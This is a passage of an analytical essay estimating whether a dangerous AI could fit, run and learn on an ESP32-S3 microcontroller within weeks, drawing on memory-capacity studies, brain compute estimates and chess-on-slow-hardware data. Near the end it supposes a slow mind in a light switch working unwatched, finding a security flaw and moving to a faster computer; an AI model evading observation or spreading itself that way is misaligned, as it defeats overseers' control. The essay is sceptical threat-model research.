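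But a dangerous machine wouldn't need everything a person remembers. An AI wouldn't need to know song lyrics or the faces of old classmates to break into a power station. So 10 GB is closer to an upper limit than to a requirement. The only estimate of the minimum is Byrnes's hunch that 16 MB is too little, and it can't be much more than a hunch, because nobody has worked out which parts of a person's knowledge are dispensable.

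### Whether compact storage makes thinking slower

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, read a draft of Byrnes's essay and objected that memory and computation trade off against each other. If the brain spreads a little information over many synapses, it may do so because using the information then takes less computation. In that case, an AI that compressed the same information into 10 GB would need far more computation than the brain does.

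A commenter on the essay gave the example of storing a three-dimensional scene. A neural network can store the scene very compactly, but the program has to compute with every parameter in the network to find the colour of a single point. A large indexed table takes much more space, but the program only has to look up one entry.

Byrnes replied that if this explained the brain's layout, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, and it doesn't seem to. Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10^11 operations. On Byrnes's figures, a tenth of the cortex performs 10^13 operations per second, so a thought lasting 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10^12. GPT-3, the more compact system, therefore uses a tenth as many operations. The commenter used a lower figure for the brain and got roughly the same number of operations for both. Equating a thought with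 one pass through GPT-3 is so loose that a factor of ten means little, but neither calculation shows the brain needing far fewer operations than GPT-3, as Cannell's objection requires.

slvDev's story model is a small example of the same trade-off, since its big lookup table takes up a lot of space but costs almost no arithmetic. If Cannell is right, squeezing a mind into 24 MB would make it even slower on a chip that is already very slow. If Byrnes is right, compression is cheap, but a human-sized store of knowledge still takes up gigabytes after compression. The on-chip claim is in trouble either way, unless a dangerous mind can know much less than a person.

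In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes added a difficulty for any mind that has to learn on the chip. He had originally confused the information a system stores with the capacity it needs. A learning system may have to track an enormous number of small guesses about the world, nearly all false, in case evidence gradually builds up for one of them. This would explain why engineers usually get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. A program that learned within 24 MB would therefore contain less knowledge than one trained elsewhere and compressed to 24 MB.

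### What a neural network can store in 16 MB

Experiments on artificial data have measured how much information a neural network can store. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and trained language models on short biographies written from these facts. Because the facts were random, a model could not infer them from general knowledge, and the researchers could calculate exactly how many bits it must have stored to get them right. For instance, a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits to store.

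The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs. Reaching that capacity took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures they stored 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Junk text caused a larger loss: when it made up seven eighths of the training text, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it.

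In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. To isolate memorisation, they trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, and enlarged the dataset until the models could memorise no more. Their models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so the result applies directly to models small enough to fit on a microcontroller. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra memory was wasted.

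The number depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels. In all these experiments, though, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

Applied to the ESP32-S3's 16 MB of flash, the measurements give:

| Storage format | Parameters that fit | Knowledge per parameter | Total knowledge |
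|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits each (Morris and colleagues) | 8 million | 3.5 bits | 28 million bits |
| 8 bits each (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 16 million | 2 bits | 32 million bits |
| 4 bits each (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 32 million | 0.7 bits | 22 million bits |
| Perfect compression | does not apply | does not apply | 128 million bits |

A neural network stored in the flash could hold about 3 to 4 MB of knowledge. No method could store more than 128 million bits (16 MB) there, because that is the flash's total capacity.

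Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If the true figure is near that limit, the chip could hold about one part in 440 of that knowledge, and less than 1% even with perfect compression. No human expert knows all of Wikipedia, so a fairer test is to set aside 12.5 million bits for English and see what the remaining capacity would hold.

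The 8-bit format leaves about 20 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate covers 20.5 billion words, or just under 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. At that rate, the remaining space would hold the facts from 29 million words, or about 290 textbooks of 100,000 words each, which is probably more than most specialists have read closely.

This is the most favourable calculation for the on-chip claim, and several of its assumptions are generous. The estimate of knowledge per word is the researchers' belief, not a measurement. The figure of 2 bits per parameter assumes that the model sees each fact 1,000 times in training and that the training data contains no junk. Storing the whole library would also leave no room for the ability to reason with it. slvDev's story model illustrates the problem. According to *esp32-ai-tinystories*, it produces fluent nonsense outside the kind of story it was trained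 on because its small dense core doesn't store facts. Still, the limit on how many facts 24 MB can hold does not by itself rule out a dangerous mind of that size.

### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that very powerful predictors have to be complex. This proof may not establish how much stored information a dangerous intelligence needs.

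The theorem is about programs that read a sequence of ones and zeros and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least *n*, give or take a constant that doesn't depend on *n*. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

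To prove this, we can write a program that runs any given predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor gets every bit of that output wrong. The program is the predictor with a few lines added, so the sequence it outputs is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity, and to predict all sequences up to a given complexity, a predictor must be more complex than that.

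The board's 24 MB is 192 million bits. Leaving aside the constant, no program that fits on it can learn every sequence that a 30 MB program could generate. But a dangerous program wouldn't need to learn all of them, and Legg shows that simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. A program that always predicts zero, for example, will learn a sequence of a billion random bits followed by zeros forever. Legg also describes one short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can produce in fewer than 2^*n* steps for all *n* beyond some point. That includes practically anything a real computer could generate. Only sequences that take extremely long to compute require a complex predictor, and there is no reason to think that breaking into a computer or persuading a guard involves any of those.

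The short predictor is far too slow to use because it tries every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each. After only 30 bits of data, one prediction takes about 5 × 10^18 steps, which would take the ESP32-S3 roughly 150 years at a billion steps per second. The predictor also rereads the entire sequence each time, and the theorem doesn't count the memory that holds it. Legg's theorem is therefore about the length of the learning program. It sets no minimum for how much knowledge a system must store to be good at a particular task, and it doesn't show that 24 MB is too small for a dangerous mind.

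### Looking things up

A small machine intelligence could also keep most of its knowledge elsewhere. The ESP32-S3 has Wi-Fi, so a program on it could look up the boiling point of ether or a router's default password instead of storing them. It could also work some things out when needed, as a person can sometimes derive a forgotten formula.

Recent evidence supports treating facts separately from skills. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. Among the 93 models of known size, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the number of correct answers rose steadily with each doubling of size. Newer models answered no more questions correctly than older models of the same size. By contrast, Li cites a trend on ordinary benchmarks in which capability per parameter doubles about every three and a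 half months.

Li explains that a better method can be shorter than a worse one, but an arbitrary fact can't be shortened. For example, nobody can deduce the year a minor museum opened, and specifying it takes about 9 bits even if it is known to fall within the last 500 years. A system can't recompute facts like these, so it has to store or fetch them.

The chip can download facts quickly, since an encyclopaedia article is only a few thousand bytes. Facts can also be stored on a slow memory card, because a system needs so few of them at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixture-of-experts models using only 8.8% of their parameters at a time still stored nearly as much knowledge as ordinary models of the same total size. Human memory may work similarly. Byrnes points out that people often fail to remember something until a friend jogs their memory, which suggests that most of what they know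 is inactive until another thought leads to it.

Skills are different, because a system has to run them. To make good use of an encyclopaedia, it has to identify what information it lacks, choose a sensible source, interpret the article and detect any errors in it. slvDev's story model would still only write stories for three-year-olds if it had all of Wikipedia on a memory card. The chip could send its hard questions to a larger model, but then the intelligence would be in the larger model, as in the remote claim. It could instead download the larger model's parameters a piece at a time over a wireless link and run the model itself, but that would involve the same long wait for every token as reading them from a memory card.

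The storage premise therefore depends on how little space the skills can take up, and nobody knows. Chess offers some support for the premise. Byrnes guesses that a network of fewer than 50 million parameters can play it at a superhuman level. At 4 bits each, those parameters would take up less than 25 MB, which is almost exactly what the microcontroller board has. He also quotes a 2018 remark by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, that a mind as smart as a crow but designed for science and engineering might conceivably outcompete humans at them. But research and conflict with people lack the few fixed rules and fully visible position of a chess game, and Christiano offered the crow as a possibility that nobody could yet rule out.

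The trend that Li cites gives another rough estimate, of when a model as capable as gpt-oss-20b might fit on the board. gpt-oss-20b takes up about 10 GB at 4 bits per parameter, some 440 times the board's 24 MB. Closing that gap would take nearly nine doublings, or about two and a half years at one doubling every three and a half months. This extrapolation is very shaky, because the trend comes from much larger models and must stop somewhere, and a model of 50 million parameters needs a good part of its capacity just to handle English. gpt-oss-20b is also well short of a dangerous machine intelligence. But the calculation is a reason not to treat 24 MB as a safe limit just because today's capable models are hundreds of times bigger.

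## How much computing speed a dangerous intelligence needs

A mind small enough to fit in the microcontroller's 24 MB would still have to run on a chip that does only 10^8 to 10^9 operations per second. Most estimates of the speed it would need are based on how fast a computer must be to do the same work as the human brain, which can do the planning and research that a dangerous intelligence would have to do.

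### Estimates from the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it unusually well, and roboticists had already written programs that did similar work. His calculation has three steps:

1. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times per second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
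2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s, and he was right, since an RTX 4090 very nearly does. On the same scale, the ESP32-S3 has about the computing speed of half a retina, or of a few houseflies.

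The weak point is the assumption that the retina only detects edges and movement. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and preferred to count the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives these figures:

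- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each neuron spikes about 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
- Reproducing the effect of one arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Working out when each neuron should fire adds a similar amount. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

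These estimates give a speed that would be enough, but the on-chip claim depends on the minimum speed needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows that a bridge can be built with that many bricks, but a better design might use far fewer.

Byrnes lowered Carlsmith's figures in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He thinks 10^14 is a much better guess than 10^15 for the number of synapses, that 0.1 spikes per second is more realistic than 1, and that one FLOP is plenty for each spike arriving at a synapse. That gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Byrnes would divide this by roughly 100, because a program that used the brain's methods directly would waste less computation than one that simulated neurons. He admits he has no justification for that number, and he treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

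On this basis, Byrnes is 75% confident that one RTX 4090 could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that engineers have had a few years to make the program efficient. His biggest worry is that they will overlook some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation and use brute force instead. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast from 108 people was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans, about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound.

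### Four weeks of thought on the chip

If human-speed thought takes 10^14 FLOP/s, the ESP32-S3 is 100,000 to a million times too slow. Four weeks is about 2.4 million seconds, so in that time the chip would get through 2.4 to 24 seconds of human thought. The result for other estimates is:

| Speed needed for human-speed thought | Basis | Human thought in four weeks on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Top of Carlsmith's range | 2.4 to 24 milliseconds |
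| 10^15 | Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | 0.24 to 2.4 seconds |
| 10^14 | Moravec, and Byrnes's upper bound | 2.4 to 24 seconds |
| 10^12 | Byrnes's higher count, divided by 100 | 4 to 40 minutes |
| 10^11 | Byrnes's lower count, divided by 100 | 40 minutes to 7 hours |
| 10^9 | No published estimate | 3 days to 4 weeks |

For the chip to think at human speed, the figure of 10^14 would have to be too high by five or six powers of ten. But a dangerous system might not need human speed. If 40 hours of expert thought, spread over the four weeks, were enough to do serious harm, the figure would have to be too high by only four or five powers of ten. Byrnes's own discount of 100 accounts for two of those.

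### Why the true figure could be far lower

Byrnes supports that discount with an analogy to a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate a calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated chip multiply them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude longer because it must track thousands of components. Simulating neurons to produce thought may be just as wasteful.

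He later added the real example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer who tried to write an emulator, a program that imitates the console, that was exact in every detail struggled to get it to run at full speed on a 3 GHz PC, which is a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, rougher emulators ran the same games quite well on 25 MHz PCs. The exact emulator therefore needed about 120 times the clock speed, which happens to be close to Byrnes's factor of 100.

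But even the rough emulators needed a PC with eight times the console's clock speed. The example shows how much effort a programmer can waste by copying too much detail. It doesn't show that clever software can do the console's job in fewer operations than the console used, which is the kind of saving the on-chip claim needs.

slvDev's simulated fly has the same problem on the ESP32-S3 itself. By Moravec's reckoning, a 100,000-neuron housefly is worth about 100 million instructions per second, so the chip should handle one easily. But it needs 1.7 seconds per decision to simulate about half that many neurons. Moravec's figure is for efficient programs that do the same job as whole groups of neurons, and he says himself that it's probably too low for simulating them one at a time. Either the simulation wastes most of its effort or Moravec was too optimistic about flies, and nobody has written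 the efficient fly program that would settle it.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) conclude in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* that a superintelligence would use more electricity than the United States can generate. They base this on a very detailed simulation of 10 million mouse neurons, which ran at about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and took more than eight hours to compute each simulated second. Simulating a human brain in real time at that level of detail would take around 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. However, their conclusion largely depends on ruling out "shortcuts" through clever code from the start. An AI agent that does skilled work on a server with a peak of 10^16 FLOP/s is already a shortcut of the kind they exclude.

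### Chess on slow machines

Chess is the best evidence that a task can need far less computation than the brain seems to devote to it. Christiano argued that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess far better than any human. Byrnes thinks this is plausible, since a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and each spike takes one FLOP to process, a bee's brain performs the equivalent of 10^8 to 10^9 FLOP/s, the same range assumed for the ESP32-S3.

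Moravec had used chess to support his estimate. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it reasonable that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to such an odd problem.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how much of that speed was necessary. He took Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, and limited the number of positions it could examine, to imitate slower and slower computers. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of about 2850 Elo at about 70 million instructions per second, the speed of a 486 PC from 1994. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeated the test with speeds measured on actual PCs and found that reaching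 that rating took a home computer from 1997. Such a computer ran a few hundred million instructions per second, roughly the speed of an ESP32-S3.

Deep Blue therefore used roughly 10,000 to 40,000 times more computation than world-champion chess requires, so Moravec's cross-check fails. By his own estimate of the brain's computing speed, chess at that level needs less than a 300,000th of Kasparov's brainpower rather than a thirtieth.

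Tournament play on a phone has confirmed this. In August 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires that included grandmasters, with nine wins and a draw. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) gives its performance rating as 2938. It ran on an HTC phone with a 528 MHz processor, according to HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*. Ten games are a small sample, and a phone has far more working memory than a microcontroller, but the phone's clock speed is about the same as that of the ESP32-S3's two cores combined.

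Chess programs on actual microcontrollers are weaker. The CT800, a home-made chess computer, uses a 168 MHz microcontroller with 196 KiB of working memory, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *CT800*. The chess site Chessengeria rates it at 2100 to 2200, the level of a strong club player. Hackaday's *Dog Plays Chess on ESP32* (2024) gives a rating of about 2100 for a program on the ESP32, the predecessor of the ESP32-S3. However, the program's developer wrote in the comments that it was rated 2200 on a PC and was a few hundred points weaker on the ESP32.

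If research and scheming were like chess, the brain-based figure could easily be 100,000 or a million times too high, so it would not rule out a dangerous intelligence on a microcontroller.

### What language models add

Language models are a more relevant comparison than chess, because they already do some of the work that a dangerous intelligence would do. gpt-oss-20b, which fixes 60.7% of the bugs on a standard software test, needs about 7 × 10^9 operations per token. Running it at ten tokens per second, which is faster than anyone types, takes about 7 × 10^10 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of Byrnes's upper bound.

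This model isn't dangerous in the sense used here, and it certainly doesn't match von Neumann. It may need many more words than a person to think a problem through. But it shows that, for at least some skilled work, the gap can be narrowed by about three powers of ten without any discovery about how the brain works. The remaining gap to the microcontroller is a factor of 70 to 700.

In four weeks, the chip's arithmetic allows about 340,000 tokens, equal to just over nine hours of the model's work at ten tokens per second. If the chip works on one text at a time, the need to read the parameters from a memory card reduces this to 45 minutes of work or less. Both figures are much more favorable to the on-chip claim than 24 seconds, but they are for a system that falls well short of what the claim requires. This comparison does not cover how quickly better methods might close the rest of the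 gap.

### Why it might not be

The objection that a 286 is too slow for live video also applies, in part, to the ESP32-S3. In examples Moravec collected from thirty years of robot vision, a program needed a million instructions per second to follow a white line, 100 million to follow a road, a billion to sense its surroundings coarsely in three dimensions, and ten billion to find objects in clutter. The ESP32-S3's speed falls between those needed for road following and coarse three-dimensional sensing.

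The ESP32-S3 could do harder vision tasks if given more time. Programs needed about an hour to find objects in clutter at 10 million instructions per second, so the chip would need a little over a minute. A newer image-recognition network that Carlsmith discusses uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, which would take the chip one to ten seconds. That is far too slow for controlling a robot in a fight, but fast enough for reading a warning label.

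Cannell (2023) makes a more general objection in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, arguing that chess and Go are misleading because their worlds are tiny. A small network can predict everything that happens on a Go board, so making the network bigger soon stops helping, and most of a human player's brain is wasted on the game. The real world is far more complicated, and bigger networks keep getting better at predicting it, with no limit in sight, so Cannell thinks the brain is about the right size for it.

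A commenter replied that AI also beat the best humans at Dota 2, a video game far more complicated than Go, and asked how complicated a task must be before brains catch up. Cannell's argument doesn't include a threshold, but gpt-oss-20b is some evidence for his view that brains catch up as tasks get more complicated. It needs about 200 times as much computation per second as Stockfish needed to match Kasparov, and it is still a much weaker programmer than Kasparov was a chess player.

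Christiano's crow example supports the same conclusion. Crows have one to two billion neurons, about a hundredth of the human number, so scaling 10^14 FLOP/s down in proportion gives about 10^12. Even if a crow-sized mind were enough for science, the microcontroller would be 1,000 to 10,000 times too slow. The largest mind it could run at full speed is about the size of a bee's.

### Old consoles and the limits of cleverness

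Cannell also doubts that anyone will find a program that is many powers of ten more efficient than the brain. He compares evolution to the games industry, where programmers learned to get nearly everything out of each new console within a few years. They reached the limits of the Atari 2600 long ago, and no programmer, however brilliant, will make it run a modern game engine. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution tested circuits for intelligence and arrived at similar designs in several distant lineages. AI researchers then ended up with neural networks too. Cannell takes this as a sign that no radically better design remains to be found.

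Hippke's chess results weaken the argument that programmers have surely exhausted this hardware by now. Talented people had competed to write chess programs since the 1950s, yet they left a factor of 100 to 1,000 unused. A home computer from 1997 could have played at Kasparov's level, but PC programs didn't reach that level until about 2006, on much faster machines.

But it wasn't wrong by five or six powers of ten. Hippke guessed that the gain from better chess software would always stay below three powers of ten, because a very slow machine can't do much whatever program it runs. His measurements show that losing speed weakens Stockfish more when it is already slow. Halving the number of positions it could examine per move lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points when it started from 17 million, but by 335 points when it started from 8,500.

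Yudkowsky, however, argues in a passage Cannell quotes that a good enough programmer could build a general intelligence that needs fewer operations in total than the brain. A neuron can manage only about 100 steps in a row each second, so the brain has to use huge numbers of neurons in parallel. A computer chip can do hundreds of millions of steps in a row each second, and he reasons that some tasks must take far fewer operations when done as a long series of steps.

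Cannell replies that a modern chip contains around 100 billion transistors, and that running one instruction at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. This is a good reply for a data centre but a poor one for a microcontroller, which has far fewer circuits to leave idle. The ESP32-S3 has to work almost entirely through long chains of steps. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much of thinking could be done in sequence, and the savings might be a factor of two or a million.

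### The dispute about thermodynamic limits

Part of Cannell's case was about energy, and it led to a long public argument in 2023. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. Yudkowsky had written that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic limit requires. Cannell answered that this limit is unrealistic. By his account, erasing a bit reliably takes about 1 eV, a synapse performs something like a small multiplication, which takes thousands of eV, and sending signals along wires uses a great deal more, so the brain is already close to the best energy efficiency that is practical.

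DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputed each step. A computer could in principle recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit. The minimum energy for an 8-bit multiplication is about 0.32 eV, rather than thousands. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell accepted in the comments that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", meaning the kind of computer that people know how to build.

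One entry in the prize contest that followed compared an ordinary coaxial cable with what Cannell considered the theoretical minimum energy for sending information along a wire. On paper, the cable could use less than a hundredth of that energy. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organiser began very sympathetic to Cannell and became much more sceptical, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. Experts had already disagreed about the brain's energy efficiency. Jess Riedel, a physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). David Wolpert presumed that evolution had highly optimised the brain for energy efficiency because it uses so much energy (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor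 David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020).

The dispute over the brain's efficiency barely affects the microcontroller question, because it is about energy per operation, while the on-chip claim depends on the number of operations. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) summarises Cannell's view as being that the brain is near the frontier for practical 10-watt computers. If he is right, a perfect chip using the same power as an ESP32-S3 with its radio off, a few tenths of a watt, could run at a few per cent of human speed and get through most of a day of human thought in four weeks. The actual ESP32-S3 is far slower because it has two small cores, not because of thermodynamics.

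### Memory bandwidth

Reaching a processor's rated FLOP/s also requires data to arrive fast enough. Carlsmith warns that his estimates can't show which real computers would match a brain, because a machine may spend much of its time waiting for data. Byrnes thinks a gaming PC would avoid this problem. The RTX 4090 graphics card reads about 1,000 GB per second, so it could read 10 GB, his original estimate of human memory, 100 times per second.

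The microcontroller is in a worse position. slvDev's story model, which already spends much of its time waiting for memory, reads about 15 MB of parameters per second. At that rate, reading a mind that filled all 24 MB would take 1.6 seconds. This would hardly matter if the mind only had to look up a few facts at a time, but a mind this small would have to consist mostly of skills, which a program has to run in full. Limited bandwidth therefore removes some of the benefit of any clever program.

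### A slow but clever mind

The table above already allows for a very slow mind that makes up for its lack of speed with cleverness, because a mind that reaches the same conclusions in fewer operations needs less computing speed. Besides cleverness, a slow mind has only patience, which is useful only if no one involved needs to act quickly.

If thinking at human speed takes 10^14 FLOP/s, giving the chip weeks to run would not make up for its low speed. It would need between 28 hours and 12 days to do one second of human thinking, and might need a decade to compose a single email.

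At 10^11, on the chip's best assumed speed, the mind would be a hundred times slower than a person. A reply that takes someone ten seconds to think of would take it 17 minutes, which is too slow for a phone call but fast enough for email. It could also write small ordinary programs that run at the chip's full speed and react much faster than it can think. The rule-writing model *llmOS* is already a simple version of this. A slow mind inside a light switch might also have a long time to work undisturbed, because nobody watches a light switch closely.

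At a hundredth of human speed, the program would still get only seven hours of thought in four weeks. That isn't enough to outmanoeuvre people who have noticed the problem, since they think a hundred times as fast and any of them can unplug the chip. But it might be enough for a brilliant program to find one security flaw in a faster computer on the same network, and if the program moved there, it would no longer be slow.

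## Whether the program could be found or improved on small hardware in weeks

The estimate of seven hours of thought in four weeks assumes that somebody has already loaded a finished program onto the chip. A microcontroller that grew into something dangerous would start without one. Within weeks, and using only its own two cores, it would have to find the right program, learn the necessary information, or improve itself from a modest start.

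At 10^8 to 10^9 operations per second, the ESP32-S3 can perform 2.4 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^15 operations in four weeks. All the searching, learning and experimenting must fit within that total, and learning takes more computation than running a finished model. During training, a neural network makes a prediction, and the training program compares it with the right answer. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. Engineers usually count six operations per parameter for each token of training text, compared with two for running the model.

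### Models that people have trained on the chip

People train language models on microcontrollers. In *esp32gpt*, the developer duggan describes a model with 4,192 parameters that learns to invent names on the older ESP32. At the start of training, its predictions are almost random guesses among 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. After 1,000 steps, each on one name from a list of 32,000, its uncertainty is about the same as choosing among seven or eight equally likely symbols. It then produces names such as "arona" and "malie".

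Training in this project takes between five and six times as much memory as the parameters alone. The parameters take up 17 KB, the corrections to them another 17 KB, the two running averages that the training method keeps for every parameter 34 KB, and intermediate results 25 KB. The original program, which duggan adapted, would have needed far more because it records every multiplication and addition so that it can work backwards through them. Those records fill 1 to 2 MB for one name, and the chip has only 520 KB, so duggan worked out the formulas for the corrections by hand.

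A larger model, with 319,000 parameters, writes in Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*. According to pavelai, in *An SLM trained on $8 ESP32-S3*, it was trained entirely on the chip in two days. It makes mistakes and can't hold a conversation. The project's author said in the same discussion that an AI generated the code under the author's direction, and that the author chose the design. So a much bigger computer still helped to produce the learning program.

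The Klingon model is close to the limit of what the chip can train in the usual way. Each parameter is stored with its correction and two running averages. If each of these four numbers takes 4 bytes, a parameter needs 16 bytes, and the 8 MB of PSRAM has room for about 500,000 parameters, with no space for intermediate results. Storing the numbers less precisely might make room for a few times as many. A memory card would hold many more, but the chip would have to read and rewrite them constantly over a slow connection.

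slvDev's story model, though it learned on a bigger computer, makes a useful unit of cost. At about 4.2 bytes per token, the 300 MB of training text that *esp32-ai-tinystories* lists is roughly 71 million tokens. The model does arithmetic on about 3 million of its parameters for each token, so a single pass through the text takes around 1.3 × 10^15 operations. The ESP32-S3 would need 15 days for this at the top of its assumed speed range and five months at the bottom. At the speed it actually reached when running the model, it would need about eight months.

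Four weeks of arithmetic is therefore enough, at best, to train one or two writers of stories for three-year-olds.

### The cost of learning what an adult knows

A human upbringing gives a rough idea of how much computation it takes to train a more capable mind. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP/s, which Byrnes considers a conservative upper bound for the brain, comes to about 6 × 10^22 operations. The microcontroller would need 2 million to 20 million years to perform that many. To finish in four weeks, it would have to learn the same things with 26 million to 260 million times less computation.

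Other estimates are higher. One that *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* discusses takes a central figure of 10^24 operations, about 30 years of learning at 10^15 FLOP/s, and multiplies it by roughly a thousand because computers may learn much less efficiently than brains. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates that training a human-level system takes 10^24 to 10^26 operations. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in 2022, using about 2 × 10^25 operations according to *Foom & Doom 1*, and leading models have used more since then.

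Byrnes's lower estimates of the brain's computation make the shortfall much smaller. If human-speed thought takes only 10^11 FLOP/s, twenty years of it is 6 × 10^19 operations, and the chip could fall short by a factor of as little as 26,000.

Another estimate starts from the chip's 16 MB of storage. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, a network of 16 million parameters at 8 bits each could hold the facts from about 290 textbooks, but only if it saw each fact around 1,000 times. Training it 1,000 times over on the 29 million words in those textbooks takes about 3.7 × 10^18 operations. This is a very crude way to fill 16 MB, and the resulting program would store many facts but might not be able to reason. Still, if a dangerous mind could fit in that space and learn in that way, the chip would fall short of the computation needed by a factor of about 1,500 to 15,000, much less than tens of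 millions.

| Training task | Operations | Time at 10^9 per second | Time at 10^8 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story model, one pass through its text | 1.3 × 10^15 | 15 days | 5 months |
| Filling the flash with textbook facts | 3.7 × 10^18 | 120 years | 1,200 years |
| 20 years of human learning at 10^11 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^19 | 2,000 years | 20,000 years |
| 20 years of human learning at 10^14 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^22 | 2 million years | 20 million years |
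| 30 years of human learning at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 30 million years | 300 million years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 630 million years | 6 billion years |

A twenty-year upbringing may be longer than an AI needs, because children spend much of it asleep or learning things unrelated to research or breaking into computers. If an AI could skip nine tenths of it, the human figures in the table would fall by a factor of ten, but the chip would still need at least two centuries.

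Training time is also a problem, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. This ratio is very low by the standards of AI. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had put it at "several hundred million", which Byrnes thinks was an extrapolation from language models. But even with the low ratio, a chip that could run an adult mind at exactly human speed would take 20 years to train one from scratch. To do it in four weeks, the chip would have to run that mind at 260 times human speed.

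Byrnes doesn't have a good explanation for the difference between the two ratios. Other people have proposed that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died of other things long before that. Byrnes suspects this is partly true but doubts that it is most of the answer. If it were, a good learning program might gain a great deal from more training than humans get, which would help a data centre but not a microcontroller.

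### Searching for the program blindly

If a dangerous 24 MB program exists, a computer can in principle find it by trying every possible program. Universal search, which Leonid Levin devised in the 1970s, is an orderly way to do this. It runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. For any problem whose solutions are easy to check, it finds an answer within a constant factor of the time the best program would take.

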